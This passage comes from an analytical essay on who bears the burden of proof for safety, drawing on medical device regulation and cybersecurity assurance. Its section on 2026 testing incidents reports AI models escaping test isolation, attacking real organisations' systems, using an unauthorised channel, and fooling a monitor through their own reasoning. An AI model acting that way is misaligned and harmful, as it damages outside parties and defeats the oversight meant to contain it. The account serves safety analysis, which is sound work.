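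Some safeguards work against harms that nobody predicted. A backup protects a customer's data whether a coding agent, a thief or a burst pipe destroys the original. Isolation, spending limits and an emergency stop are similarly general. Layering such safeguards reduces unforeseen harm, but nobody knows by how much, because they can't be tested against a danger no one has thought of.

Staged release limits the number of people exposed while a company learns. Suppose the coding agent has an unforeseen fault that would harm 1 in 100 customers a year. If the company releases the agent to all 20,000 customers, it should expect 200 cases in the first year. If it starts with 200 customers for three months, it gains 50 customer-years of experience. The fault has about a 40% chance of appearing in that time, and if it does, it will probably harm only one customer. But if nothing goes wrong, the rule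 of three excludes only faults that affect more than about 1 in 17 customers a year.

Early users may also differ from later ones. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners, who are unlikely to try to build weapons, so their experience is weak evidence of how the public might misuse it. Anthropic noted that the general release of Fable 5, the public version, had created new pathways to harm.

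Monitoring after release provides evidence of how people use a system, including in ways that nobody predicted, but this evidence often arrives after the harm has started. Makers of medical devices have to collect it. AI developers have an advantage over most manufacturers because they can keep detailed records of what their systems did and search them for earlier cases when they learn of a new danger.

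### The testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

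The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in a partner's test environment had left them connected. In one case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and it then broke into a security company's infrastructure. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

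#### Had anyone listed the hazard?

Developers had already listed the general danger. OpenAI's 2023 framework covered models that escape their developer's control, and Anthropic's February report described eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself to an outside server. The eight did not include a break-in at an unrelated company during a test, but Anthropic had claimed only that these pathways, together with others that had similar causes and safeguards, covered "the vast majority of relevant risk".

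Anthropic's September assessment attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. Anthropic had already reported milder cases of both. Fable 5, for example, had persuaded itself to fix prices in a simulated business. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as more severe examples of known failures. Under that classification, they would not add to a Good-Turing count of new kinds of failure, although they changed the company's view of how much damage the known kinds could do.

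Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area. Its first review found attacks in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. When Anthropic later simulated such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the simulation encouraged misconduct and the model was correct when it concluded that the targets were fake. Even so, the behaviour seems to have been rare in the reviewed runs mainly because the situation was rare, so many more runs of the old tests might have revealed little.

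A structured hazard search could plausibly have found the gap if it had covered what a model does when it can't finish its task. Before OpenAI's incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another through an unauthorised channel. In the fourth Anthropic incident, the model tried to abort its task eight times. Leveson observed that accidents often happen when a controller's picture of a process doesn't match reality. That also applies here, since Anthropic and its partner both thought the connection was closed.

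It is less clear whether anybody had warned Anthropic. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the company for information about the incidents. His office later published a letter complaining that Anthropic had not fully answered whether people inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent communicating through the unauthorised channel, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant these findings were, and testing resumed. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to uncover the activity. Monitoring had produced the evidence almost eight weeks earlier, but nobody had listed it as a hazard.

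#### What the earlier claims covered

Anthropic repeated its February rating of "very low" for misalignment risk when it introduced Mythos 5. The incidents didn't refute that rating, because they caused nothing close to a catastrophe. But the rating was irrelevant to the organisations whose systems the models entered, since it had never covered harm on that smaller scale.

In its February report, Anthropic said that its argument would be in doubt if an audited model attempted an unexpected, "egregiously misaligned action" that could substantially raise the risk from one of the eight pathways. The recent incidents came close to meeting this condition, though one could argue that an attack on an outside company doesn't raise any of those risks. Anthropic still cited the incidents when it raised its rating in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger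 "Model 2"* (2026). The August report also listed eight pathways and rated the risk from any others as low, mainly because the company had looked carefully and found none. That is weak evidence, because the company's tests had just missed an important situation.

The fourth incident bears more directly on the February rating. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main model the February report assessed. Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Knowing about it wouldn't necessarily have changed the rating, but the company's records already contained relevant evidence when it made the claim.

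The statement that the models had no internet access was an absence claim, so a single connection could refute it, yet nobody corrected it for months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

#### What the companies changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that effort had "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The filters on Anthropic's released products would have blocked the attacks, but testers had removed them to measure the models' full ability, so a safety argument based on those filters didn't apply to the tests.

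Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape or any unexpected internet access. It now asks partners to:

- verify that the environment is isolated before each evaluation;
- confirm that the task is solvable;
- state which targets and actions are permitted;
- monitor the model in real time and stop a run that goes outside those limits.

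It also calls for partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false.

Closing the internet connection would have prevented the four incidents, but it isn't a complete solution. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

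OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible for its incident, delayed some training, tightened isolation, and spent more on monitoring its models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also lists a centralised incident response process among the changes, which should make teams less likely to miss each other's early warnings.

Anthropic's July review missed some transcripts, and it found the fourth incident only after noticing the omission while preparing material for METR's independent investigation. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for further cases, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe. This is good evidence about this kind of incident, but much weaker evidence about harms that leave no sign of internet access, because Anthropic wasn't looking for those.

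A monitor can also make the same mistake as the model it watches. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after learning what to look for.

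Anthropic has added the missing situation to its standard tests and expects that other gaps remain. In the new simulation, the later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs. The new test will help Anthropic measure whether that improves. Verified isolation and the ability to stop a run will probably help more against a danger that nobody has listed, because they can limit the damage before anyone understands the cause.

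## How medical device regulation assigns the burden of proof

After the testing incidents of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decided for themselves what to change. A company that makes heart valves, by contrast, must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new valve is safe enough before selling it in the United States. But the FDA reviews only a small share of devices this thoroughly. Most others need only resemble a device already on sale, or need no review at all.

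### Reasonable assurance

Makers of high-risk devices must give "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Under 21 CFR 860.7 (FDA, 2012), which explains this phrase, a device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks. The evidence must also demonstrate "the absence of unreasonable risk of illness or injury". Like the safety standard for cars, this is a claim that the risk is acceptable, with no number attached. The claim covers only the device's intended uses, when it comes with adequate directions and warnings.

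Because this definition counts benefits, the FDA also requires evidence of them. A device is considered effective only if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for, and the evidence must come mainly from well-controlled studies.

The manufacturer must ensure that evidence of a device's safety exists and give it to the FDA. It may submit any kind of evidence, but the FDA relies only on valid scientific evidence, which ranges from controlled trials to well-documented case histories. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions don't count as evidence that a device is safe, although the agency may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable. This asymmetry is sensible because one patient's recovery can't rule out faults in a device, even though one patient's injury can reveal them.

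Missing evidence also counts against the maker. US law sorts devices into three classes, from low-risk products such as toothbrushes (class I) to high-risk ones such as heart valves (class III). Under the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), a new kind of device goes into class III if there is too little information to justify lighter regulation and the device either supports life or presents a potential unreasonable risk. According to the eCFR's *Implants and life-supporting or life-sustaining devices*, expert panels must recommend class III for any implant unless they determine that class III isn't necessary. Anthropic's former "cannot rule out" rule treated doubt similarly, but Anthropic itself judged whether doubt remained.

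### The ISO 14971 process

Device makers around the world organise this work with ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019. For an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, the process looks like this:

1. **Plan.** The maker writes down its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the pump. It also needs criteria for risks whose probability nobody can estimate.
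2. **Identify hazards.** It considers the intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as a nurse who types 100 instead of 10.
3. **Estimate risk.** It estimates the probability and severity of the harm from each hazard, such as an overdose.
4. **Reduce risk.** Where a risk exceeds the criteria, the maker looks first for a safer design, then for protective measures such as alarms, and only then turns to warnings and training.
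5. **Judge the residual risk.** If a risk still fails the criteria and the maker can't practicably reduce it further, the maker may accept it only if the medical benefits outweigh it. Otherwise it must change the pump or its intended use.
6. **Judge the total.** The maker assesses the residual risk from all the hazards together.
7. **Monitor.** It collects information from production and use, and reopens the analysis if an estimate turns out to be wrong.

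ISO 14971 sets no risk limits, so two pump makers can follow it correctly and accept different risks. But it covers the total risk, which a list of separate claims leaves out, and it addresses what makers don't know. Its companion for medical software, IEC 62304, requires makers to assume that the software will fail when they decide how rigorously to develop it, so their decision depends more on how severe the harm could be than on a guess about how often the software will fail.

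EU law is stricter than ISO 14971 about when a maker may stop reducing risk. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires makers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Suppose a pump maker sets a limit of one serious overdose in 100,000 treatments and meets it, but an extra sensor would cut the rate to one in a million. The maker could leave the sensor out under ISO 14971 alone, but under EU law it should fit the sensor unless doing so would make the pump worse for patients in some other way. A regulator can therefore fault a pump for lacking a feasible improvement even if it meets its maker's own limit.

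### Artificial heart valves

The FDA sets numerical limits on the complication rates of new heart valves. *The Story of OPC* (Grunkemeier, 2023) describes their origin. At a workshop in 1993, the FDA proposed that makers test new valves in randomised trials. The industry's trade association instead proposed comparing each new valve with "objective performance criteria", the complication rates of valves already in use. The FDA adopted this idea in 1994 and based the criteria on published results covering more than 45,000 valve-years (one valve-year is one patient living with the valve for one year) and on data from earlier applications.

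A new valve passes if the evidence shows that its true complication rate is less than twice the reference rate. For a complication with a reference rate of 1.2% a year, the limit is 2.4%. Grunkemeier puts the required sample at 800 valve-years. With that sample, there is a 5% chance of passing a valve whose true rate is exactly at the limit, and a 20% chance of failing one whose true rate equals the reference rate.

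In 800 valve-years, a valve at the limit should have about 19 complications, and a valve at the reference rate about 10. If complications occur independently and the FDA passes any valve with 12 or fewer, it will pass the valve at the limit about 6% of the time and the valve at the reference rate about 83% of the time. Both figures are close to the intended ones. The result is a bounded-risk claim, and the rule sets the chance of each kind of error in advance.

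Medtronic's Avalus valve, which is made from cow tissue, shows how the test works in practice. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* covers 864 patients and 834.2 valve-years, counted from 31 days after surgery:

| Complication | Events | Yearly rate | Upper 95% bound | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clots that travel in the blood | 14 | 1.7% | 2.55% | 5.0% |
| Clots on the valve | 0 | 0% | 0.36% | 0.4% |
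| All bleeding | 30 | 3.6% | 4.81% | 2.8% |
| Major bleeding | 21 | 2.5% | 3.55% | 1.8% |
| All leaks around the valve | 5 | 0.6% | 1.18% | 2.4% |
| Major leaks around the valve | 0 | 0% | 0.36% | 1.2% |
| Infection | 11 | 1.3% | 2.11% | 2.4% |

Two of the complications never occurred in 834 valve-years, but that doesn't prove they never happen. The FDA nevertheless gave an upper bound of 0.00% for both. The table uses the rule of three instead, which gives 0.36%.

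The valve failed both bleeding criteria. Even the observed rates were above the limits, so the trial's small size was not the only reason. The FDA approved the valve anyway in July 2017, on the grounds that detailed analyses didn't directly link the bleeding to it. *One-year outcomes associated with a novel stented bovine pericardial aortic bioprosthesis* (Sabik, Rao and colleagues, 2018) reports that 17 of the 21 major bleeds occurred in patients who were taking blood thinners or similar drugs for conditions they already had. It also reports that a rival valve had a nearly identical rate of major bleeding, 2.6%.

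This explanation is plausible, although Medtronic paid for the study and employed one of its authors. But the criteria counted bleeding from any such drug, whatever the reason for taking it, and the FDA set the result aside after seeing the data. *Safety, effectiveness and haemodynamic performance of a new stented aortic valve bioprosthesis* (Klautz, Kappetein and colleagues, 2017), an earlier analysis of the same trial, had found that the valve failed the same two criteria. Missing the criteria didn't prevent approval, but it did force the FDA to explain in public why it approved the valve.

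The test is also weak for the rarest complications. Sabik and colleagues explain that the 800 valve-year figure comes from the 1.2% reference rate and leaves out three complications with lower rates. The reference rate for clots on the valve is only 0.2%. With 834 valve-years, a valve must have no such clots to pass, and a valve exactly as good as the reference has only a 19% chance of having none. In *Safety, Effectiveness, and Hemodynamic Performance of the Bovine Pericardium Organic Valvular Bioprosthesis*, a study of another valve, a clot in one patient put that valve above the recommended value.

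Another weakness is that the method assumes a constant risk over time. It treats 800 patients followed for one year like 80 patients followed for ten. But tissue valves wear out, and only 100 Avalus patients had reached their two-year visit when Medtronic applied. Longer studies after approval provide some of the missing data. For one rival valve, the FDA required eight years of data from at least 101 patients, as *Eight-year outcomes of aortic valve replacement with the Carpentier-Edwards PERIMOUNT Magna Ease valve* reports. Even if none of the 101 had a particular complication, the study could rule out only an eight-year risk above about 3%.

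Grunkemeier, who helped develop the method, judges it a success. Only one approved heart valve has left the market because of complications after surgery. That valve had not gone through the test, because the FDA approved it as a change to an existing valve, and a later analysis showed it would have failed it. This is encouraging but is a single case, and makers may also have dropped bad designs for other reasons.

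International standards later relaxed the rule. In the revision Grunkemeier describes, a new valve's observed rate only has to be below twice the reference rate, with no margin for chance. With the 1.2% reference rate and 800 valve-years, a valve whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass about 54% of the time instead of about 5%. The committee also lowered the reference rates, which partly offsets the change.

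### Approval by comparison

The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found that about 1% of devices entering the US market had premarket approval, the full review that heart valves receive. About two-thirds were exempt from review before sale, and about a third used a route called 510(k), named after a section of the law.

Under 510(k), the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA can ask for clinical data but doesn't have to.

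A maker seeking 510(k) clearance still bears the burden of proof, but has less to prove than one seeking premarket approval. Premarket approval requires evidence that the device's benefits outweigh its risks. A 510(k) clearance requires evidence that the device is no worse than an older one, called the predicate, which may never have been tested. Congress created the 510(k) route in 1976, when thousands of devices were already in use. The FDA sorted those devices by type into risk classes without evaluating each one, and later devices could then use them as predicates.

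The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) route. The institute concluded that 510(k), with some exceptions, was not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and could not do so as long as the standard was equivalence to any earlier device. It recommended that Congress replace the route. It also found substantial weaknesses in how the FDA tracked devices after sale, and said that guidance on checking software was insufficient to prevent serious failures.

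The committee found that the available data were too poor to support confident conclusions about devices on the market. It still didn't believe that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis, because doctors' continued use of the older devices gave at least some confidence in them. This is reasonable for devices that fail visibly, such as a clamp that breaks, but less convincing for slow or subtle harms, which are hard to detect without good data.

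### Metal-on-metal hips

The ASR XL, an artificial hip made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, had already caused this kind of slow harm. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its ancestry back more than five decades through 95 different devices. Hips of this kind were officially class III, but the FDA had never finished moving such older types to premarket approval, so manufacturers could still get them cleared through 510(k).

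Metal wearing off the joint can damage the surrounding tissue, and surgeons then have to replace the implant. In England and Wales, about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed such a revision within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. *Living with a recalled implant* reports that about 93,000 people received an ASR hip of either type between 2003 and the 2010 recall.

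Regulators had evidence well before the recall. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) reports that Australia's joint replacement registry first noted high revision rates in 2007. Britain's benchmark was a revision rate of 10% at ten years, which people commonly read as 1% a year. In 2009 the British registry reported a rate of 7.5% at three years for the ASR's resurfacing version, more than twice the 3% that this reading would allow. The British regulator issued advice but didn't stop surgeons from using the implant, and DePuy withdrew it worldwide in August 2010.

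The benchmark identified a bad implant but didn't require anyone to act. Once the implant was on sale, the burden of proof had in effect shifted from its maker, which no longer had to show that it was safe, to surgeons and registries, who had to show that it was dangerous. DePuy first responded by advising surgeons to change their technique, and its parent company later denied in court that the hip was defective.

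According to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, a 2016 order required makers of metal-on-metal total hips to stop selling them until they obtained premarket approval. The order came 40 years after Congress created the three device classes.

### The case for 510(k)

In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, Shapiro (2014), a lawyer who practises in this field, defends the route by arguing that the system Congress planned in 1976 was unworkable. Sorting existing devices into classes took 14 years, and the FDA issued very few of the performance standards that were supposed to control moderate-risk devices. In fiscal year 2013 the FDA granted 2,895 clearances and 44 premarket approvals, and Shapiro thinks it was impractical to expect the agency to apply the more demanding review widely. On this view, the hips show that the FDA was slow to reclassify high-risk devices, not that comparison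 is wrong for moderate-risk ones.

*The 510(k) Program* (FDA, 2014) adds that the agency classifies devices by how much control they need to be reasonably safe, and a cleared device is subject to the same controls as its predicate. Those controls help if they are adequate, but the Institute of Medicine found that most types of class II device had no special controls or performance standards.

Both sides cite recalls. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?* describes a study of 113 recalls in the most serious category between 2005 and 2009. Of these, 80 (71%) involved devices cleared through 510(k), but that is less than the route's share of reviewed devices, which Shapiro puts at about 98%.

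Recall rates per device also appear to favour 510(k). *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration 510(k) Clearance and Premarket Approval* put the probability of a recall within nine years at 12.6% for cleared devices and 32.0% for those with premarket approval. For the most serious recalls, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that makers had recalled 6.2% of 3,194 such devices, but only 0.3% in the most serious category.

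These comparisons suggest that most moderate-risk devices do reasonably well without a full review, but they don't show that the lighter review is safer. The FDA reserves premarket approval for the most dangerous devices, and a faulty pacemaker is more likely to prompt a serious recall than a faulty bandage. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the problem. The hip implants are better evidence about what happens when a high-risk device gets the lighter review.

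### Equivalence and marginal risk

A 510(k) clearance resembles the marginal-risk clauses in AI developers' policies because both judge a new product against what is already available. Both can therefore let risk grow through a series of small increases. If each generation of a device fails 5% more often than the last, a difference too small for a small study to detect, the tenth generation after the original will fail about 63% more often than the original.

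The heart valve criteria reduce this problem by using a reference rate based on many valves and thousands of patients, so one bad valve reaching the market barely changes the limit for the next. The limit can still move when a committee revises the reference rates, as happened with the international standard.

Showing that a new product is as safe as the last one is also a weaker assurance for a frontier AI model than for an artificial hip. A patient usually gets one hip instead of another, so if the new hip is no worse, the patient's risk hasn't risen. But a new AI model adds to the models that criminals can already use, so it can increase the total risk even if it is no more dangerous than the last one.

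### Safety cases for infusion pumps

Infusion pumps are moderate-risk devices that normally reach the US market through 510(k). Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with them, including injuries and deaths, and manufacturers issued 87 recalls. Common causes included software errors, confusing controls, and mechanical or electrical faults. Many of these pumps had passed a comparison with an earlier pump, but the comparison did little to reveal faults that the two pumps shared.

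In April 2010 the FDA proposed that makers of new infusion pumps submit a safety case, and it kept the recommendation in its final guidance of December 2014. A maker would claim, for example, that its pump delivers the right dose, list the hazards that could prevent this, and link each one to a safeguard and to test results. This gave reviewers an argument to examine instead of separate test reports. It also asked makers to argue directly that the pump was safe, on a regulatory route that otherwise depends on comparison with a device already on the market.

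The FDA's request made safety cases part of ordinary work for one group of American device makers, and the industry's standards association published guidance on writing them. It is much less clear whether patients benefited. Serious recalls continued, but many of the recalled pumps were older designs, so their failures don't show whether the new approach works. The FDA also asked for better testing with real users at the same time, so any improvement is hard to attribute to the safety cases. The agency did not extend the request to devices in general. The example shows that a regulator can demand safety cases from an industry that isn't used to them, but it doesn't fill the gap in evidence that Habli and colleagues admitted.

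### AI devices that change after approval

A heart valve stays the same after a surgeon implants it. Software that looks for strokes on brain scans can change whenever its maker retrains it, and a significant change would normally require a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, US law has let a maker ask for approval of future changes in advance. The FDA's current guidance on these "predetermined change control plans", which it reissued in August 2025, asks for three things:

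- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the acceptance criteria;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control those risks.

The maker of the stroke software might plan to retrain it on scans from new hospitals and promise to release an update under the plan only if the software still finds at least 90% of strokes in an independent set of scans. The maker can't use the plan to turn the software into a cancer detector, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

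This arrangement avoids a weakness of most AI developers' policies, because a regulator examines the maker's proposed acceptance criterion before the maker knows whether the update will pass. But it works only for changes that someone can describe in advance. Retraining a general-purpose model may change hundreds of abilities at once, including some that nobody thought to test.

Performance can also decline when the software stays the same, for example because a hospital buys new scanners. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices explain how they would monitor performance in use. An FDA rule that took effect in February 2026 aligned its quality system requirements with the international standard ISO 13485, which calls for risk management throughout a product's development and for feedback after sale. Neither the guidance nor the rule sets a general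 limit on how often an AI device may be wrong. Makers of devices that connect to a network also have cybersecurity duties.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

A regulator could apply much of the FDA's method to frontier AI. It could require developers to supply the evidence, treat missing evidence as a reason for closer review, and examine the acceptance criteria before the tests begin. It could also have outsiders classify the failures. In the Avalus trial, an independent committee decided which complications counted, so Medtronic couldn't reclassify a bad result on its own.

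Intended use is harder to apply to AI. The U.S. Code requires the FDA to judge a device for the people it is meant for and under the conditions in its labelling. A developer could meet that standard for a model that only summarises medical records, but not easily for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. The FDA also weighs benefits and risks that mostly fall on the same patient, who can refuse treatment. But if a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the victims may never have used the model or had any say in its release.

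Sample size is also a practical limit. Eight hundred valve-years are enough because the complications are fairly common. If the maker of a coding agent wanted the same error levels for a limit of 1 in 20,000 customer-years, and the agent's true rate was half that limit, it would need about 384,000 customer-years of evidence. A popular product could conceivably reach that total after release, but it is far more than most companies could collect beforehand.

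Outcomes also have to be measurable. Doctors can detect, date and count clots, then compare the rate with that of earlier valves. Lost databases and wrong diagnoses are similar enough to clots for the method to work. But nobody has a reference rate for AI-enabled attacks or for models that escape control, and even if one existed, society might not accept twice that rate.

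## How cybersecurity assurance assigns the burden of proof

Heart valves fail by accident, so a trial with several hundred patients is good evidence about the next patient. Software can fail by accident too, but it also fails because attackers look for the rare conditions in which it breaks. For decades, makers could sell most software without showing that it would withstand attack, and outsiders had to prove each flaw after release. New laws in Europe and the United States move part of the burden of proof to the makers.

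### What an attacker does to a probability

Suppose a coding agent destroys data in one ordinary task in 10 million, because a rare string of characters in a file makes it delete everything. A customer who runs 20,000 tasks a year should expect one accident every 500 years. But an attacker who discovers the string can put it in a file that the agent will read, and the probability of a loss is then close to 1. Tests on ordinary tasks could measure the accident rate correctly and still not bound the risk from attack. The attacker can also be an AI model, as in the testing incidents of 2026.

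Lin and colleagues give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the receiver can detect accidental damage. A 32-bit checksum misses random damage about once in 4 billion cases. But someone who deliberately alters the message can calculate a matching checksum, and the receiver will not detect the change. To prevent this, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

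Statistical tests can mislead in a similar way. The digits of pi look random, but they would make a bad secret key because an attacker can calculate them too. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audits 12 studies of secret keys derived from biological data, several of which presented good randomness scores as evidence of strength. Of the 24 security claims it examined, it rated 14 unsupported and the other ten only partially supported.

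### Bounds on the attacker

A company can rarely estimate how likely an attack is, but it can sometimes limit what an attacker with given resources could achieve, as cryptographers routinely do. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. An attacker who tries a trillion keys a second for a century therefore has about a 1 in 10^17 chance of finding the right one, a bound too low for any amount of testing to support.

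The bound assumes that the attacker can do no better than guess. Many cryptographic proofs justify such an assumption by showing that anyone who broke the system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve in practice. The proof gives no assurance if the problem turns out to be easy, or if the attacker does something the proof's model leaves out, such as stealing the key.

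This limitation came up when the US standards institute, NIST, held a contest for a new encryption standard. The designers of one candidate, DFC, had proved that it resisted certain kinds of attack. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, other researchers then applied attacks that the proof did not cover to reduced versions of the cipher. The designers acknowledged that "provable security is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability".

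Researchers can measure the effort needed to break into a whole computer system, though nobody can calculate it. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, describes a Swedish experiment in which students tried to breach a system. Their break-in times appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. Under that distribution, an attacker has a 22% chance of getting in within an hour and an 86% chance within eight.

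The rule of three has a counterpart for breach times. If breach times are exponential, T hours of failed attacks support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the average time to breach is at least about T/3. For example, thirty hours of failed attacks support an average of at least about ten hours. The figure applies only to attackers with the same skill and access as the testers, and it no longer holds once somebody publishes a working method.

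### Herley's argument

Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that much security advice cannot be refuted by any observation. The argument, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, goes like this:

1. Call a system secure if it will avoid bad outcomes.
2. A successful attack shows that a system is not secure. Years without an attack don't show that it is secure, because an attack may still come.
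3. Suppose an expert claims that a measure, such as a long password, is necessary for security. To refute this, a critic would have to find a secure system that lacks the measure.
4. By step 2, nobody can identify a secure system by observation. So no observation can refute the expert.

One successful attack on a system that has a security measure refutes the claim that the measure is sufficient. Claims that a measure is necessary are harder to refute. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but that doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one, since somebody could guess the password tomorrow.

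Defining security as meeting a list of goals gives people something to check, but a system can meet every goal and still be breached by an attack that nobody listed. Herley argues that even the weaker claim that a measure improves security isn't refuted by equal outcomes with and without it, just as passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, a comparison would probably need millions of users and several years to detect a difference.

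As a result, a new attack can justify adding a measure, but no observation justifies removing one. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because people assume a measure is necessary until a sceptic proves otherwise, which the sceptic can't do. The accumulated measures can also be impossible to follow. For example, someone who followed the advice to use a different password for every account, and had 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords, would have to memorise the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi.

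The argument applies only to predictions with no time limit, and Herley accepts that a prediction with a stated period can be proved false. "Without this filter, somebody will use the model to write malicious software" cannot be refuted, but adding "within a month" makes it testable, provided that somebody would notice such use. Herley also suggests stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. If it makes no difference under those conditions, the claim is false.

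### Replies to Herley

Pavlovic had already made the first half of the argument in *Towards a Science of Trust* (2015). He held that tests can prove a system insecure but never secure, and concluded that "every security claim has a lifetime".

Herley's later paper with van Oorschot, *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, criticised security researchers for relying on unfalsifiable claims and for neglecting the difference between mathematical proofs and facts about real machines. The main objection came from Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), who argued in *Practicing a Science of Security* that this standard of science is outdated. Meteorologists can't create hurricanes and palaeontologists can't cause extinctions, but both learn from structured observation. Security researchers do the same when they study how people choose passwords, so Spring, Moore and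 Pym consider the field already a science.

This is a good defence of the field, but it doesn't answer Herley's objection to the claims he criticised. A case study might make it more plausible that a long password helps, but an adviser who says "you are not secure without one" still hasn't said what evidence would count against the advice. Herley's complaint about waste also doesn't depend on Popper's definition of science, as the 2016 paper points out.

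In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) accepts that any sufficiently large software system probably contains exploitable flaws, and proposes using each successful attack to improve both the system and the method that failed to find the flaw. Repeating this process should narrow the gap between what researchers prove and how real systems behave, but it doesn't determine when the gap is small enough. This fits Singhal's point that defence against an adaptive attacker has no natural stopping point.

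In *Uncertainty in security*, Dekker (2025) applies Herley's argument to organisations. By Dekker's count, NIST's cybersecurity framework has grown from 400 controls to about 1,200, because managers find it easy to approve a control and hard to remove one. Controls can also cause harm, as when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers in 2024. An organisation can at least measure such harm, even when it can't measure how many attacks a control prevents.

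### The claim behind each kind of evidence

Security assurance uses several methods, and a good result from each supports a different claim:

| Evidence | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria certificate | Evaluators checked the stated protections to a stated depth | Flaws they missed, and attackers outside the stated assumptions |
| Penetration test | These testers did not get in with this much time and access | More skilled or patient attackers |
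| Bug bounty | No participant reported a qualifying flaw for the reward offered | People who didn't look, kept quiet or sold the flaw elsewhere |
| Formal verification | A model of the system lacks a defined kind of flaw, if listed assumptions hold | Everything outside the model |

The Common Criteria are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, which Dekker traces to the "Orange Book" that the US Department of Defense published in 1983. A product's maker states what the product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions, and an independent laboratory evaluates it. The seven assurance levels run from functional testing to a formally verified design. A higher level means a more rigorous evaluation, not that the product has fewer flaws. Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002, but the requirements assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual attempts to break in. The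 certificate could therefore be accurate but provide little assurance for a computer on the open internet.

In a penetration test, experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission. A break-in proves that the system has a flaw, but a failed attempt shows only that the testers couldn't get in with the hours, skills and access they had. The report has to state those three things to support even this limited claim.

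A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. If nobody claims a $25,000 reward, finding a flaw may take more than $25,000 worth of effort. But Dekker notes that criminals also trade in flaws, so someone may have found one and been offered more for it. Flaws remain even after intense scrutiny. Böhme reports that at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024, one person, Manfred Paul, successfully attacked Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge.

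### What the seL4 proof covers

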